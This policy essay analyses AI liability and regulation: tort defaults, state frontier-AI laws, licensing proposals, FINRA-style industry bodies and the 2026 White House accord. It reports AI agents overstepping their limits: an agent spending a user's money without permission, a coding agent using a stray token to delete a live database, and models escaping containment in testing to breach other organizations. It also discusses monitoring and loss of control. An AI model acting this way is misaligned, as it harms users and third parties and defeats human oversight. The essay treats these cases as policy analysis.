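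They mainly recommend regulating what people do with AI and its consequences, which is also the brief's starting point. They would regulate models by technical features, such as the computing power used in training, only if rules on uses were impractical, the harm was severe and plausible, and the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. One of their examples is a model helping someone make biological weapons. Their paper therefore supports the brief's general approach better than it supports the brief's extra duties for general-purpose models.

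### Open-source models and copyright

A company that downloads an open-source model usually gets no guarantee with it, and Huttenlocher and colleagues would hold the company responsible for how the model behaves in its service. They want open-source developers to declare intended uses and build guardrails as commercial ones do, though they recognize that open access makes flaws easier to find but also makes guardrails easier to remove. Wang and colleagues add that people anywhere can download these models, which makes it harder for any one country to enforce its rules. On copyright, the brief left open whether developers may train on protected works without permission. In June 2025, a federal judge ruled that training Anthropic's models on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Wang and colleagues wrote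 in 2026 that AI companies still faced major lawsuits over both training and output. By 2023, Microsoft had promised to cover paying customers' copyright losses if they kept its filters on, much like the guarantees Huttenlocher and colleagues want for other failures.

### State laws on frontier AI

Three states have passed laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share a basic template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state.

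| Law | In force | Usual deadline for incident reports | Annual independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | No |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | From January 1, 2028 |

New York lawmakers dropped audits from the final version of their act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois requires audits for frontier developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, so that the state no longer relies only on what companies report about themselves. Illinois also requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

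The incident reports come closest to the brief's drug-industry model. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued for them in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested. They wrote that even perfect safety rules can't prevent every serious harm, and that existing regulators could deal with many of the problems that reports uncover, perhaps without new powers over AI. Huttenlocher and colleagues would probably agree.

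But the state laws cover a much narrower set of harms than the brief does. SB 53, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, which excludes harms like a hiring tool wrongly rejecting 10,000 nurses.

The laws also don't give victims a new way to get compensation. Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The maximum first penalty is 0.2% of the audit rule's revenue threshold. Private parties can't sue under New York's act either. Published frameworks could still help people who sue under ordinary law by giving a court some idea of what a careful developer does.

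### Agents that act with little supervision

An AI agent pursues a goal by taking actions, such as buying goods or running code. The toaster test fits agents poorly because it depends on whether the user put the system to irresponsible use, and an agent can cause harm while doing a sensible task.

In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of the reporter Geoffrey Fowler's money on eggs without his permission (Haykel, 2025, *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*). Fowler had logged Operator into his grocery account, which gave it access to his payment details. OpenAI's safeguards should have made it ask before buying anything. Under the brief's default, OpenAI would be responsible, because it was not irresponsible of Fowler to log a shopping agent into his account.

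US courts might reach a different result, because most states reduce or refuse compensation when the victim is partly at fault. Suppose an agent wastes $1,000 and a court finds the user 30% to blame. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and Washington, D.C., the user gets nothing. In almost every other state, the user gets $700. If the user is 50% to blame, 35 states would award $500 and ten more would award nothing. Haykel worries that developers will often be able to argue that users share at least half the blame. Huttenlocher and colleagues don't discuss how to divide fault between a provider and a user.

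Haykel suggests that legislatures shift some of the burden of proof to developers. If a victim showed that the harm occurred because an agent departed from published reliability methods or industry best practice, courts would presume the developer liable. The developer could avoid liability by showing that it had met the applicable standards or, if there were none, had maintained reasonable safeguards. Under the brief's default, a victim would have to prove less, which may matter because, as Haykel notes, clear standards for AI development don't yet exist.

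The RISE Act, a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would instead make licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, responsible for errors made by the AI systems they use. It would protect developers from liability for those errors as long as they publish detailed documentation and aren't reckless or fraudulent. This assumes that professionals can spot the errors, whereas under the brief's proposal, the provider would have to prove that the user should have known better.

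Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it can still dispute causation and foreseeability. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson also refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors, according to Brinsa's *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026).

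The companies involved may still dispute which of them is responsible. Brinsa describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. A Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 encountered a credential problem in a test environment. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held PocketOS's live database.

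Under the brief's rule, the first to be held responsible would be Cursor, which provided the finished service, and PocketOS, which used it. Cursor could argue that it was irresponsible to leave a powerful token where the agent could reach it, but it would struggle to show that this was unforeseeable. Anthropic would share responsibility only if its model had not performed as promised. The cloud company whose token allowed the deletion isn't part of the AI stack, though it might have prevented the loss by asking for confirmation.

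In other cases there is no customer to blame. Stan (2026) reported in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of containment during testing in summer 2026 and breached other organizations. A victim suing for negligence would have to show that the developer hadn't taken reasonable care. Monroy writes in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may see an agent's unexpected behavior as foreseeable evidence of weak safeguards, which would help the victim.

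But reasonable care may not be enough to remove the risk, a problem Hawthorne raises in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*. A careful developer would then owe nothing under negligence law, and the victim would bear the loss. The alternative is strict liability, under which developers would pay for the damage however careful they were. American law already applies this rule to blasting with explosives. Taken literally, the brief's default has nearly the same effect, because a developer who can't blame an irresponsible user has no excuse. Huttenlocher and colleagues never call it strict liability, and their phrase "in most cases" leaves courts room to make exceptions.

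## Licensing, a new agency or a supervised industry body

Some AI products have no regulator, and a lawsuit may come too late to prevent serious damage. For these cases, Huttenlocher and colleagues write that the federal government may need a new agency. It would handle only problems that are outside the fields agencies already regulate and that a system of audits, like the one for company accounts, can't deal with. For example, no sector agency covers AI companions for teenagers, but the new agency would have little reason to step in if auditors could reliably expose the harmful ones.

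Huttenlocher and colleagues want the agency's scope as narrow as possible, because people use AI for almost everything and a single agency would struggle to oversee it all. The FDA would keep regulating diagnostic software. The new agency's technical staff would also advise the FDA and other sector agencies, which could be its most useful job if those agencies can't recruit enough experts.

An existing agency could do the work instead if it had a regulatory mission, enough prestige to attract skilled staff, and no controversies from its other work that could interfere, but few agencies qualify. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) reviewed the main candidates and found a drawback in each, such as the Federal Trade Commission's political baggage and the Commerce Department's tendency to favor industry. Thomas would still build a supervisor around the Commerce Department's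 Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), because it has the right expertise.

### How an industry body like FINRA works

The brief also suggests leaving much of the detailed work to a self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. Its example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which does this for US securities brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

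Most firms that trade securities for the public have to belong to FINRA, which the industry funds. If a FINRA examiner finds that a broker has been trading constantly in a retired customer's account just to collect commissions, FINRA can fine the broker or bar them from the industry. The broker can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC also reviews FINRA's rules and can change them. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry, according to Thomas.

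Huttenlocher and colleagues say in a single sentence that a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for AI would develop standards and oversee how companies implement them. For example, an SRO might write a test of how AI companions respond to a user who mentions suicide, then check that companies run it. The brief doesn't specify who would have to join, who would pay, or whether the SRO could keep a product off the market.

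Huttenlocher told MIT that a responsive regulator is needed because people and machines interact in complex ways, and that a government considering new agencies should look at a supervised industry body. He said this would not mean "handing over the keys to the store", because the body would still be "government-chartered and overseen".

FINRA's history supports him more on oversight than on responsiveness. In the 1930s Congress left the stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, then chairman of the SEC, said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hope never to use it. Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to review and alter the industry's rules, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Cato accepts that some of this change was justified. But approvals and appeals take time, so an SRO loses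 some of its speed as supervision tightens.

### The licensing proposals of 2023

Unlike the brief, three prominent proposals from the same year based their rules mainly on what a model can do. All three included licensing, which requires developers to get government permission before building or releasing certain AI systems.

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI efforts above a certain scale of capabilities. The agency could revoke the license of a company that broke its safety standards. Altman suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and he also wanted independent audits. Under this plan, the government could stop both development and release.

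Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired that hearing, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, published a framework in September. It would require companies to get a license to develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as face recognition. An independent oversight body would grant the licenses and could audit applicants. To qualify, developers would have to test models before deployment, manage risks and report harmful incidents. The framework would also rely on liability, by allowing victims to sue.

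In *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues proposed rules for highly capable models whose abilities might threaten public safety. They gave three reasons for acting early: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after deployment, and models can spread quickly once someone steals or publishes them. Developers would assess the risks before deployment and let outsiders check their work. A regulator could enforce the standards with penalties, or governments could require a license to deploy a frontier model and perhaps to develop one.

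### Catastrophic risks

The three licensing proposals address a serious gap in the brief. Huttenlocher and colleagues don't discuss people asking chatbots for help with biological weapons, or AI systems escaping their developers' control. Rules for medicine or lending don't cover such a request, and an escaped system may not be doing any job that an agency regulates. The brief also sets no capability threshold above which a model would face extra checks.

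Their framework may also apply too late. It relies heavily on the purpose that a provider declares before deployment, but a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, as in the breaches by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in summer 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that by the end of September, Anthropic had reported four such cases and Meta had disclosed a similar one. A declaration about how customers should use these models would not have prevented these incidents.

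A defender of the brief could reply that its new agency is meant to handle risks that sector regulators don't cover, which would include catastrophic ones. I think this settles who would be responsible, but not what they could do. The agency would need the power to inspect models before release and probably to block some of them, and the brief mentions neither power. Its scope might be narrow in the sense that it would oversee only a handful of models, but these would be the main products of some of the country's largest companies.

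The Cato Institute would keep more of the sector approach. It proposes several private evaluation bodies, each supervised by a different agency. For example, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could supervise the one for hacking risks, and the Department of Health and Human Services the one for biological risks. CAISI would decide which models are capable enough to need testing and set a minimum standard for all the evaluators. This would handle misuse fairly well. But no agency is an obvious choice to supervise testing for loss of control, because a model that evades its developer could cause harm in any field.

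### The 2026 plans for a standards body

The federal government began intervening in AI model releases in 2026 without a licensing law. In June, President Trump signed an order asking developers for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in a draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). That month, Anthropic temporarily disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of export controls. OpenAI significantly changed its Sol model before release at the government's request. Both companies called the government's actions excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

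On July 14, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a more formal system in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The leading labs would fund a federally supervised standards body modeled on FINRA. Its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community, according to Fortune (2026). Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities.

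Submission would be voluntary at first. SiliconANGLE quotes Hassabis as writing that frontier models "would be required to pass" the tests before deployment in the United States once the tests had proved reliable. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that the body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers grew. Hassabis would therefore give an SRO much more power than Huttenlocher and colleagues would, but over far fewer systems.

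Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The article, which Claims Journal republished, said that Trump hadn't yet reviewed the plan and that its funding, its tests and the SEC's exact role were unclear. Fortune says the SEC was chosen because it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to SROs and oversee them. That claim seems to be wrong, because Thomas notes that Congress has also used supervised SROs for futures trading, the reliability of the electric grid and horse racing. The SEC has the most experience with SROs, but Thomas doubts that it has the expertise or security clearances to judge whether a model could help make a weapon.

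Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the administration drafted an executive order on federal oversight, but it didn't win enough internal support. Li Jia (李佳), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese summary of the original reporting, adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

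In September the three companies were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. Its founders were still debating whether it should test models itself, which CAISI already does, and no report has set out its enforcement powers. The companies invoke FINRA's name for credibility, but their plan has no equivalent of the SEC, which oversees FINRA. Huttenlocher's whole defense of the model rested on that oversight.

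OpenAI traces the joint project to Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nobody involved in these plans appears to have credited the MIT brief.

### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

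- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them.

The accord covers training, which the brief mostly doesn't, and includes a request that companies make sure their models don't hack into other systems. But it creates no legal duties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and the text leaves open the possibility that its measures could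 become law.

The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in October, according to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who from 2017 to 2020 headed the SEC, which supervises FINRA. On December 3 the task force met six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) and published deadlines. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will only "aim" to hold a board committee review by that date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

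Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They may also start before anyone has agreed on how to audit a frontier model, since the Standards Authority that would certify them might not exist until 2027. The brief calls for public auditing standards because of this risk.

| Plan | Membership | Government supervision | Power to block a release |
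|---|---|---|---|
| MIT brief's SRO | Not specified | Federal oversight | Not specified |
| Hassabis's standards body | Frontier developers, voluntary at first | Federal oversight | Yes, once its tests become mandatory |
| Treasury plan | Not made public | SEC | Not made public |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are founding it; rules undecided | None planned | Not set out |
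| White House accord | Six signatories | Task force tracks voluntary promises | None |

### Speed and independence

The main argument for an SRO is that it can hire people the government can't. Thomas estimates that a top AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. Congress could let an ordinary agency pay that much and change its rules quickly, but Thomas argues that it never does, whereas it has repeatedly created SROs with those freedoms.

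Thomas also thinks an SRO could be more independent than an agency. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, but he couldn't remove the board of a private SRO. Goldston, who saw the plan for an independent statistics bureau fail over presidential control, would probably recognize the problem. But independence from the president is useful only if the SRO is also independent of the companies.

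### Industry capture

Critics fear that companies would control their own regulator. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies. Bond issuers paid those agencies to rate their bonds, an arrangement that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's public majority helps, but public members can also acquire conflicts of interest.

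Nguyen and colleagues would therefore keep all AI company money away from the people who decide what counts as safe. The industry could pay for shared testing equipment instead. They also want evaluators to have guaranteed access to models, because companies currently decide with each release what evaluators may see.

Thomas would fund the SRO through a charge on companies that provide computing power, so that no single developer could threaten its budget. This is only a partial safeguard, because Google both sells computing power and develops models. Thomas's rules for the board are more convincing. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three, and each new independent member would need majority support from both groups. Companies would also have some reason to want strict enforcement against their rivals.

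### Small and open-source developers

Rules that a large company can easily afford to follow may keep a smaller one out of the market. In September 2026 Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to letting those labs write them.

A high threshold would exempt most small developers. Thomas suggests starting with models trained using at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, which only a handful of models on the market exceed. That is roughly what 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would do in four months. This threshold measures the size of a training run, not what the model can do, so Thomas wants the government supervisor to eventually replace it with a capability test. The SRO shouldn't control the threshold, because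 its existing members could profit from moving it.

Open-source models are harder to regulate because their developers can't control who runs them and may have no reason to pay for tests. Thomas would make the companies that deploy open models in the United States responsible for compliance, and would have the supervisor test some of those models at public expense. These companies would have no vote in the SRO, but the supervisor would write their rules, which would protect them from competitors on the board.

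### Constitutional limits and antitrust

Courts allow private bodies to help regulate an industry only if the government keeps the final say. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law that empowered a private horse racing regulator because the Federal Trade Commission couldn't change the regulator's rules, so Congress gave the commission that power. Similarly, in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, another appeals court found that FINRA probably couldn't expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case.

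Blocking a frontier model could cost its developer billions of dollars, so a court might well treat it like expulsion from FINRA. The Cato Institute would let private experts write tests and conduct audits, but a federal agency would decide whether to suspend a model, or at least promptly review any suspension before it took effect. Thomas would also reserve suspensions for the supervisor, though the SRO could order extra testing. Either arrangement would fit the brief, which has the SRO do "detailed work under federal oversight".

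Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, sees a serious case for delegating to private experts because the government lacks expertise and moves slowly. But in the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he warns that advocates may underestimate self-regulation's past failures and the constitutional barriers. Frazier also suggests that other countries might trust an independent evaluator more than the US government. Nguyen and colleagues expect allies to be wary of an industry-funded American body, and wariness seems more likely than trust unless the funding changes.

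A purely voluntary body avoids most of the constitutional problem because it uses no government power, but it could violate antitrust law, which *Governing AI Without Agencies* identifies as the main legal limit on private governance. If competing labs agreed to delay their models for safety, for example, someone could still sue them for restricting competition. Thomas wants Congress to create an antitrust exception for safety coordination. Until then, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which would protect the companies from antitrust liability.
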